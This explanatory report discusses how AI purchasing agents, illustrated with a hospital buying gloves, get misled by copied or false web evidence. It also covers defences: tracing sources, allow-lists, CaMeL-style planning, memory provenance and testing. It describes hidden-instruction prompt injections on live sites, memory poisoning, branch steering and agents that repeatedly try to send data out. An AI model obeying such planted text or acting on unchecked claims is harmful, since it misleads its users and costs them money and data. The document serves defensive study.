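Ron Stoner calls himself the world champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, although as far as he knows the game has never had a world championship. He wrote a press release about his claimed victory, posted it on a website that cost about $12, and cited the site in a paragraph he added to the game's Wikipedia article. Several chatbots then named him as the champion.

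The Wikipedia paragraph and the press release on what looks like an official site agree, but they amount to one source because the paragraph relies on the press release. Nothing supports the press release itself. The next step would be to look for other people who should have mentioned the event. The press release claimed players from more than twenty countries, yet none of them seems to have written about it. Stoner also suggests checking for similar phrasing in both sources and for a recent Wikipedia addition whose only citation is a newly registered site.

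This is an anecdote about one question. Stoner doesn't say how many chatbots gave the right answer or which pages they read, so nobody can tell whether the second source made them more confident. The false paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until minutes after Stoner published his account.

### When a report adds no information

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines exactly when another report is worthless. Let Θ be the fact in question, such as whether a certificate is valid, R the reports the agent already has, and Z a new one. The new report adds nothing if

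I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. If it is zero, reading Z should not change the probability of any answer. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack.

The definition depends on what the agent has already read, not on who wrote the report or how it is worded. A faithful translation of the certifier's notice adds nothing for an agent that has read the original, but it is useful to one that hasn't.

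Reports based on the same source can each add something. For example, two people who read the same forty-page factory inspection may notice different faults. But however many people summarise it, their reports together can't contain more information about the factory than the inspection does.

### Why the text can't reveal a shared root

Suppose a certificate is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and each of two reports is right 70% of the time. Both say "valid". If the second report copied the first, the probability that the certificate is valid is 70%. If the two authors checked independently, it is

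0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%

The agent sees the same two sentences whether the second report is a copy of the first or an independent check. A rule based only on the reports must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one. The best compromise is about 77%, which is 7 points too high for a copy and 7 points too low for an independent check.

Bara's proof applies this argument to any accuracy above 50%. A better model can't overcome this limit, because the text doesn't contain the missing fact. Clues such as suspiciously similar wording may still help, but the proof rules out any text-only method that is right in every case.

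### Thirty-two reports from one memo

To measure the damage, Bara had a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's quarterly revenue. The memos were somewhat inaccurate, as real documents are. For each of 300 companies, the model produced up to 32 separate reports from the same memo. A simple program pooled the reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

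Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a forecaster gives a hundred ranges at 95% confidence and 95 contain the true value, the stated confidence is accurate. If only 30 do, the ranges are far too narrow.

With one report per company, coverage was 0.940, close to the intended 0.95. With 32 reports from the same memo, it fell to 0.263, so the range missed the true revenue in almost three cases out of four. The extra reports made the program's ranges much narrower without making its estimates much more accurate.

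Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. Coverage was 0.400 when all 16 came from one memo and 0.927 when each had its own. The error therefore came from treating the reports as independent, not from their number. These results cover only one small model and one kind of invented document, but the same statistical problem would affect any program that pools reports as if they were independent.

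### How much correlated reports are worth

Suppose *m* reports each estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of a supplier's gloves that leak. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two reports have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum includes a variance for each report and a covariance for each pair, so the variance of their average is

[*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*] / *m*² = (*v*/*m*) × [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)]

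The average of *n* independent reports would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

*n* = *m* / [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)]

If *m* reports have a correlation of *r*, each counts as 1/[1 + *r*(*m* − 1)] of an independent report. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.7 therefore count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent reports.

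| Reports | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.7 | Worth if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1 |

The value can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a million reports are worth less than one and a half.

Bara shows that this discount is exact when the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated, and approximate otherwise. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

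Knowing the root isn't always enough to set the correlation *r*. The model tended to repeat its own misreadings of a memo, with a correlation of about 0.72 between them, but Bara first assumed that it made independent mistakes on each reading, and coverage drifted down to 0.850. Adding the memo's own inaccuracy gives an overall correlation of about 0.81, at which 32 reports provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Once the program allowed for this, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953.

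### Copy detectors respond to wording

Many systems try to avoid double counting by removing near-duplicates. Bara tested a typical method, which groups reports whose explanations are similar in meaning and counts each group once. The test used four reports per company, either all from one memo or each from a different memo. A program then replaced the explanations with text in similar or different styles, without changing the estimates.

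Changing the style shifted the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing the number of memos from one to four, which should have added three groups, shifted it by only 0.040, a difference that could easily be chance. At every similarity threshold, the method either merged at least 84.6% of pairs with different roots or separated at least 84.6% of pairs with the same root. Bara designed the styles to be misleading, so these figures describe a worst case, not ordinary web pages.

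On real news, detectors caught some kinds of copying better than others. Metales and colleagues found that text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second method, which measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article were missing from the earlier one, caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. When the model also invented a few details, the rate fell to 74%. The method caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add material of their own.

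The method would also work poorly for the hospital's question. Two people who independently check a glove certificate will report the same company, number and expiry date, so the second report will look like a copy of the first.

Shared mistakes are a better clue, as they are for finding search tools that share an index. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites earlier work that uses shared false values to detect copying among websites and gives the copied evidence less weight. If two trade directories list the same wrong postcode for a supplier, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. A careful attacker who writes both entries can avoid shared mistakes, so their absence doesn't prove that the entries are independent.

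### Do additional voices persuade an agent?

*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found that the number of publishers carrying a false claim made little difference to whether an agent accepted it. The agent, running the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, saw three reports of the claim that all relied on one unsupported source. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases when several publishers carried the reports and in 45 of 60 when a single publisher did, a difference that could easily be chance.

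The experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect. Half of the cases concerned event planning, and in those the agent accepted the false claim every time under both conditions. The agent could also see where each report came from. Both conditions used three reports, so the result doesn't show whether going from one report to three changes how often the agent accepts the claim.

Metales and colleagues tested both changes, using 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

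| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

The second and third columns of percentages come closest to Boots's comparison. Additional outlets had a large effect on the two small models and no clear effect on the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always believed a single report, so additional outlets could hardly increase its belief. Something similar probably explains Boots's result, since Qwen3-4B accepted most of the false claims from one publisher. A small effect from additional publishers can therefore mean that an agent is easy to fool rather than that it checks whether sources are independent.

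Rewording the copies made them more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash in the SearchGEO tests. The two small models accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports than with three. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse that preference.

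### Recognising a shared root without using it

A model may correctly identify two reports as coming from the same study and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers. In one case, GPT-5.5 was given the main paper from a migraine drug trial. When asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, it chose correctly all ten times. When asked in a separate session to assess the evidence after the second paper from the same trial was added, it called that paper independent confirmation all five times. The results were the same for two other drugs.

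The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and treat them as a single study. Krishna and colleagues gave the models a similar instruction, along with labels showing which trial each paper came from. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave credit to papers from different trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time.

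People behave much like GPT-5.5. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether its sources drew on several independent originals or all on the same one. This held even when participants had just said that agreement between independent originals was more believable. A buyer who reviews the agent's order and sees five supporting links may therefore miss the problem too.

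Newer models aren't reliably more sensitive to whether reports are independent. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how much the choices of 13 models changed when the supporting reports became independent. The change was 70.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol, which relied on each source's past accuracy instead.

Strong models can account for correlation between reports when they are told how strong it is. Shao and colleagues showed models six reports from two sources and stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right. In a case where three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth 2.64.

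When the reports were independent, telling the two strong models to count each source once made them worse. The instruction made them discard good evidence, so their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the correlation was high and hurt it when the correlation was low.

### Different models share errors

The hospital might ask a second model to confirm the first one's conclusion. If both read the same pages, a false page can mislead both. The models' own mistakes also overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

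According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models are more likely to share errors if they have the same developer or underlying design. More accurate models also share more errors, so the two best models from different companies may be less independent than expected. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers with high confidence, but the test covered only 46 questions and some of the overlap could be chance.

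Agents can also share a document collection or a tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three such agents may provide much less information than three separate messages suggest. A second model can still catch mistakes that only the first one makes, such as misreading a company number. But to check a claim, it needs different evidence, for example from another search index or directly from the certifier.

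### Count roots instead of pages

The certifier's and regulator's registers settle some of the hospital's questions outright, but no register covers the others. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a supplier's gloves passed a leak test, and reads on six pages that they did. The software follows each page's citations until it reaches a first-hand report or runs out of citations.

| Page | Where its claim comes from | Root |
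|---|---|---|
| Supplier's product page | The supplier's own test | Supplier's test |
| Trade directory | The product page | Supplier's test |
| News article | The supplier's press release | Supplier's test |
| Encyclopedia entry | The news article | Supplier's test |
| Review site | Not stated | Unknown, so treated as the supplier's test |
| University laboratory's report | The laboratory's own test | Laboratory's test |

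Grouping the pages by root reduces six confirmations to two. The supplier has an interest in the answer, so only the laboratory's test provides much evidence. If a trail leads back to a page the software has already visited, the pages in that loop have no root and provide no evidence.

The next step is to discount results that are partly dependent. If three laboratories tested gloves from the same batch and their results had a correlation of 0.7, the three tests would count as 1.25 independent ones. The hospital could estimate the correlation from past cases in which it later learned the truth. Without such data, it can assume a correlation of 1, which means counting each root once. That discards some evidence, as it did for the strong models in Shao and colleagues' test, but here the result is usually that a buyer has to check an order.

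Treating unknown ancestry as shared is the most important part of the procedure. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a claim after two apparently separate sources had reported it. Their detector recognised 92% of copies, but an attacker who published ten copies needed it to miss only one. The chance of that is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The rule accepted 57% of the copied lies, and more copies would have raised the figure. If a page counts as a new source only when the software can establish its root, a copy that the software fails to detect gains the attacker nothing. But honest pages that cite nothing also stop counting, so an obscure supplier may often have one source or none. This default should apply only to evidence in favour of an order, since a recall notice in the regulator's register needs no second root.

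The software should group copied reports before the model reads them. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that all the reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. Without that note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report. Showing the models only one report from each group of copies worked better. In a test with false claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims without this filter. With the filter, it accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. The filter also made the models reject some true claims.

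Recording the roots also helps if one of them turns out to be false, because the software can then find every conclusion that relied on it. Boots sent agents a correction after they had accepted a false claim. When the correction named only the original source, 14.4% of the agents' decisions were still invalid, compared with 8.1% when it also named the reports that depended on that source.

### What a provenance record can certify

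A provenance record lists a report's sources and the steps that produced it. If the record is genuine, it can show that a summary draws only on pages the agent has already read. But the summary still adds something if its writer contributed anything beyond those pages. A language model asked to paraphrase a page may correct or extend it from its training, which makes the model an unrecorded source.

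The record can't show that two roots are independent. If the supplier chose which gloves to send to the university laboratory, the laboratory's test and the supplier's test could both be misleading for the same reason, even though neither copied the other. The hospital should ask how the laboratory obtained its gloves.

Once independent sources carry more weight, publishers also have a reason to hide a shared origin. A page's statement that it verified something independently is only another claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that such claims changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing authenticated them. Metales and colleagues found no significant increase in acceptance when they falsely labelled copies as independent, so the effect seems to vary. The software can avoid this effect by ignoring such labels and relying on links it has followed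 itself.

Finally, a complete and honest record can lead to a false root. The supplier may have invented its leak test, or a fraudster could set up ten sham laboratories that each publish a separate result, and tracing would correctly find ten roots. Metales and colleagues leave this kind of collusion as an open problem because their filter removes only copies. The hospital can make the fraud harder by having staff look up the national accreditation body's list directly and count only tests from laboratories on it.

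## Limit what the agent may do and remember on unchecked evidence

Voting and source tracing make the purchasing agent less likely to accept a false certificate, but some false claims will still get through. The harm they do depends on what the software then allows the agent to do. The hospital can change that software, but it controls hardly any of the agent's sources.

### From a false belief to an action

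Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the glove supplier holds a valid certificate. If it can only make recommendations, a buyer can still check the claim before ordering, but an agent with access to the ordering system could place the order itself, perhaps with payment in advance. It might also email the supplier a delivery schedule, or install the supplier's ordering software because it read on a page that customers need it. If it saves the claim to memory, it could repeat these actions next month.

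The model requests an action by writing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a supplier and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call, and that software can apply a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### What researchers have seen outside the laboratory

Fraudsters have already built websites to make agents pay. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler describes two campaigns it found on live sites in 2026. One site posed as documentation for a Python library, and its hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions telling agents to treat it as the genuine site.

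Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, which it ran with 26 different models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid the fee: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, so the test shows what the models would do if no external control blocked the payment.

The DeBank test is more informative about isolation. No model accepted the imitation when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when Zscaler supplied other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Two failures are too few to estimate a rate, but they are consistent with the advice to store the addresses of important sources in advance.

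Nobody has confirmed that a victim's agent made a payment. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks. Zscaler's report documents no financial losses from the campaigns. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that they caused such losses, but an AI system wrote that summary.

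Pages of this kind seem to be rare and mostly crude. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. The 13 models they tested complied at most 8% of the time. Google scanned an archive of the public web and found mainly pranks, search promotion and experiments, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both studies searched for instructions, so neither would have counted a page that only gives a false certificate number.

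### Limits on where the agent can send data and money

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to stop an agent from leaking data through its web requests. Its headline leak rate, about 0.89 over 480 runs, comes from one small model under conditions that favoured the attacker, so it is weak evidence about other agents. The comparison of defences, which tested each one 30 times against a page with malicious instructions, is more useful.

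| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 67% |
| Both the tags and the prompt | 57% |
| List of approved domains, enforced by software | 0% |

With the approved list in place, the model still tried to send the data every time, and the software blocked it. The researchers had chosen an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list, which made it easy to block. They warn that a real attacker could send the data through an approved site that has been compromised or that forwards requests elsewhere. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on defending company agents, points out that a permitted channel such as email can also carry data out.

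A strict list of approved addresses would stop the purchasing agent from researching new suppliers, so the hospital could split the work between two programs. One would read the open web but hold no hospital data, and the other would hold the data but connect only to addresses on the list.

Payments need a similar list of approved payees. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the fraudsters asked for only a few dollars in order to stay below agents' spending limits. A cap on each payment wouldn't stop such small requests, so the hospital should also cap the daily total and have a buyer approve the first payment to any new payee, however small.

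### Designs that keep retrieved text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but no web pages, and writes the whole plan as a short program. For the gloves, the plan might be:

1. Read the supplier's certificate status from the certifier's page.
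2. If the status is "valid", order 5,000 pairs.
3. Otherwise, refer the order to a buyer.

A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns only the status. An interpreter then runs the plan. A command hidden in the page to order 50,000 pairs would never reach the planning model, so it couldn't add a step.

The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it applies the developer's rules. One rule might block payments to any bank account whose number came from a web page.

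CaMeL applies these rules while the plan is running, so it may not detect a violation until the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. Their software draws a diagram of every path the plan could take and tests each path against rules such as "no order before a recall check". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

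*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in an earlier test with simpler tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection. A purchasing agent with a few well-defined tools should lose less performance.

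### A false fact can still steer a permitted action

If the certifier's page is forged to show "valid", the interpreter follows the plan to step 2 and places the order. Untrusted data can't create a new path through the plan, but it can select an existing one, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, the plan included closing cookie notices, and an advertisement disguised as one led the agent to another site. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, has the same limitation.

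*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) measures how well common defences handle such attacks. In one of its 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the correct refund as $1,074.99. Paying refunds is part of the agent's job, so a rule about which tools it may use would not stop it from paying the higher amount.

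Across five models, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a policy restricting tool calls. With a filter that detects and removes injected text, attacks that told the agent what to do succeeded 2.4% of the time, while attacks that made false claims about the current state of affairs succeeded 12.1% of the time.

In these cases, the user had named the source that should settle the question. The hospital does the same when its software accepts a certificate's status only from the certifier's register. But Zhang, Bertran and colleagues distinguish these attacks from a falsehood in the authoritative source, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. If an attacker has altered the register, naming it as the authority makes the attack work better.

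### Match the evidence to what the hospital can undo

Independent evidence takes time to collect, so the hospital should require the most evidence for actions it can't undo. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) applies this principle to a repair robot. The robot may take a reversible step, such as reaching for a spare part, unless it knows that one of the conditions for the step is false. It must verify every condition before an irreversible step, such as removing a module from equipment that may still have power.

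Access permissions don't show whether anyone can reverse a mistake made with a tool. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility, using rules that take account of the values passed to the tool. When applied to recorded agent runs, a guard based on these classes would have held the harmful action for approval in all 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. A simpler rule that separated only reading from writing would have held it in 18. The guard added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs.

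Software can often restore a file or a database from a saved copy. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking such copies automatically. It acknowledges that they can't undo sent emails or calls to outside services, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

A right to cancel also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the earlier example, a wrong order lost £2,000 and a check cost £20, so any order with more than a 1% chance of being wrong was worth referring. If the hospital can cancel within a week for a full refund, and would notice half of the wrong orders by then, the expected loss from a wrong order falls to £1,000 and the threshold rises to 2%. If it would notice none, the threshold stays at 1%. An isolated agent will probably notice none, because it keeps reading the sources that misled it.

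The table applies this to the glove supplier. No experiment has tested these particular requirements, so the hospital would have to adjust them to its own losses.

| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the supplier to a buyer | Yes | Any relevant page, if nothing contradicts it; the suggestion lists its sources |
| Save a note about the certificate | Yes, if the note records its source | The certifier's register, fetched directly |
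| Ask for a quote | No, but the message reveals little | Contact details that match the certifier's register |
| Place an order with a week to cancel | Only within the week | The certifier's and regulator's registers, fetched that day, and a buyer's check before the week ends |
| Pay in advance or change bank details | Rarely | Both registers, a call to a number from the official company register, and a buyer's approval |
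| Install the supplier's software | Not reliably, because it may already have copied data | A valid signature from the publisher, a trial on an isolated machine, and the IT department's approval |
| Send confidential data | No | Approval from the member of staff responsible for the data; no web page is enough |
| Issue the gloves to wards | No, once staff have used them | An inspection of the delivered batch and a leak test that doesn't derive from the supplier's own |

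Where a row requires more than one source, pages that share a root count as one source. The software should also hold the action if the agent ran out of steps before it reached the evidence, for example because it was following a loop of fabricated references.

### A false memory can outlast the isolation

An agent that saved a false claim while isolated may still act on it after regaining access to honest sources. The saved note often doesn't show where the claim came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, which makes the result look like the agent's own conclusion.

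In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a threat model for this problem, *Beyond Prompt Injection*. In it, Faizan imagines a travel assistant that reads a page with hidden text naming a fictitious company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this, and a month later it sends a user with a cancelled flight to that company. The scenario is invented and involved no real assistant or traveller. Faizan illustrated it with a short simulation, which he calls "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that a well-known earlier attack on agent memory achieved its high success rates under idealised conditions.

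Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 real businesses promoting themselves, designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. Most were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft reports that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical.

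Faizan proposes scoring each memory for risk before the agent saves it. A supplier the organisation has never dealt with adds 30 points, a contradiction of an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as vendor or bank details adds 20. He reports no tests of how well the scores work. A note that a new glove supplier is certified would receive at least 50 points whether the supplier was fraudulent or honest, so a high score is only a reason to check the supplier.

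### Labels that the software enforces

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether recording the origin of each memory prevents harm. Six models each worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, such as paying suppliers. Some documents they read contained either false details, such as a wrong bank account, or standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. The table shows how often these planted items later caused a wrong action.

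| Model | No defence | Origin labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Under enforcement, the software would not act on a detail from an outside document until the user confirmed it. Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but a hospital can't assume that its model is one of them, or that the next version will behave the same way. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%.

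Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement also reduced the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86%. The first time an action depended on a genuine fact from an outside document, the user had to answer one question or give one confirmation. The software then recorded the answer as the user's own, so the number of interruptions depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, not on how many orders it places.

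These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the false documents were simple and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real buyer might confirm a false account number by checking it against the email it came from, so the agent should tell the buyer to use a different source when it asks for confirmation.

Motwani also found that software should never merge trusted and untrusted notes. When software merged them, the user's own answers inherited the untrusted label and later expired, so the more careful models asked the user the same questions again.

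Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do harm. If the hospital orders gloves every week, a false note that lasts 90 days could affect 13 orders, and one that lasts six days could affect only one. But expiry also deletes true notes. When notes expired after 20 sessions, the share of requests that lacked a needed detail rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Expiry doesn't help if the attacker still controls the agent's search when the note expires, because the agent will learn the same falsehood again. For facts that are easy to look up, such as a certificate's status, the agent should store only where to look, then fetch the answer again for each order.

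### Removing a false memory and everything based on it

Suppose the hospital discovers in June that the certificate the agent recorded in March was false. By then the agent has also noted that the company is the preferred glove supplier, scheduled a monthly order and recommended the company to another department. Deleting the March note leaves all three in place. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair that follows the consequences. For the hospital, it would work like this:

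1. Stop the monthly order and delete the false note.
2. Use the recorded origins to find every note, plan and answer that relied on it.
3. Keep whatever has independent support, such as a delivery address that a courier has confirmed.
4. Quarantine the rest, so that the agent can't use it but staff can still examine it.
5. Repeat the affected decisions with fresh evidence, obtained by a different route.

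In a test with 150 cases, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time and kept every harmless memory. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, produced a correct answer 77.3% of the time. However, the original error came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. This may be because the method keeps a conclusion if a single unaffected source supports any part of it. The hospital could require support for every part, but more work would then have to be repeated.

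Other repairs often remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tracked poisoned memories across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they both removed it and kept the harmless memories they needed in only about 56%.

These measures work only if the software records where information came from from the start. When Motwani withdrew the false documents at the end of the undefended runs, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory, because the notes had no source labels. When the notes had labels, none of the planted items remained after the withdrawal.

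Repairing the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Staff would have to cancel outstanding orders, ask the bank to recover payments, warn the other department and remove the gloves from the wards. Wang and colleagues also assume that someone has already identified the false memory, which an agent is unlikely to do while it is still isolated.

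## Test the agent and watch for signs of isolation

The hospital can repair a false memory only after someone notices it, and an isolated agent's answers look much like any other agent's. The hospital's engineers therefore need to test the agent before it places real orders, then watch for signs of isolation while it works.

### How to set up a test

The engineers could proceed in this order:

1. Save a copy of the pages the agent might retrieve for a set of purchasing questions, and give the agent a search tool that covers only this copy.
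2. Decide how much of the material the simulated attacker controls, for example none, one, three or all ten of the search results.
3. Run every question in pairs, once with the clean copy and once with the altered one, keeping everything else the same.
4. Record whether the agent met the false material, what it answered, how confident it was, what it searched for next and which actions it requested.
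5. Repeat each pair several times, because an agent's searches vary from run to run.

Testing on saved pages is less realistic than publishing false pages on the live web, but it avoids the risk of harming other people. Luo and Chen altered saved pages for FORGE because invented brands on the live web would have misled real shoppers, a harm they considered irreversible once search engines had indexed the pages. A saved copy also lets the engineers repeat the same test after each change to the agent. It can't show how likely a false page is to rank well in a real search, so they would have to estimate that separately.

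Testing an agent that writes its own queries requires more than one saved list of results. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a searchable collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 false ones. They kept a separate cache for each condition so that a false page stored during one run couldn't turn up in a clean one. The hospital would also have to reset the agent's memory between runs.

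In the test, false pages should replace genuine ones. *FORGE* (2026), a study of deep-research agents that is unrelated to Luo and Chen's benchmark, adds one to five planted documents to the real search results, ranks them all together and keeps only as many as the search originally returned. Without this limit, the agent would still see all the genuine evidence.

The test should include a case of full isolation, in which the adversary also controls the agent's follow-up searches. The agent can't find the right answer in that case, so it passes only if the order stops and goes to a buyer.

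Clean runs show how often the agent goes wrong without an attack and reveal faults in the scoring. Luo and Chen's software searched each answer for the invented brand's name. It found the name in none of 275 answers based on clean pages, and in five of 1,680 answers that models gave without any pages.

Engineers need the other records because the final answer doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Bi and colleagues tested ten models with and without a prompt warning them about false web evidence. Agents obtained new, independent evidence about the suspicious brand in about 2% of runs without the warning and about 17% with it. Warned agents did this equally often whether the false pages simply asserted a claim or added apparent certifications and test reports, but they changed their minds less often when the pages were more elaborate. They recommended the fake brand in 28.6% of runs with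 the simplest pages and 38.6% with the most elaborate ones.

Some services hide the information such an analysis needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's logs contained tool calls and final answers but no intermediate text, so Bi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had accepted a claim and later dropped it.

### SafeSearch, an automated test

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write the hundreds of test cases in *SAFESEARCH* because writing them by hand is slow. They published a first version in 2025 and extended it for ICML 2026.

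For each case, one model generates an ordinary question, a harmful outcome, the main facts for a misleading website and a checklist for judging the answer. A second model writes the website and dates it to the day of the test. The software adds it to the five real results from the agent's first search. A model then uses the checklist to judge the agent's answer. Human reviewers agreed with more than 95% of the judgments they checked.

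Some invented cases could never mislead an agent, so passing them doesn't show that an agent is robust. To remove these, the researchers first tested each case on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept it only if the model produced the harmful outcome with the false website and not without it. This filter is sensible, but every remaining case had already fooled one model, so the results probably overstate how often an ordinary misleading page would succeed.

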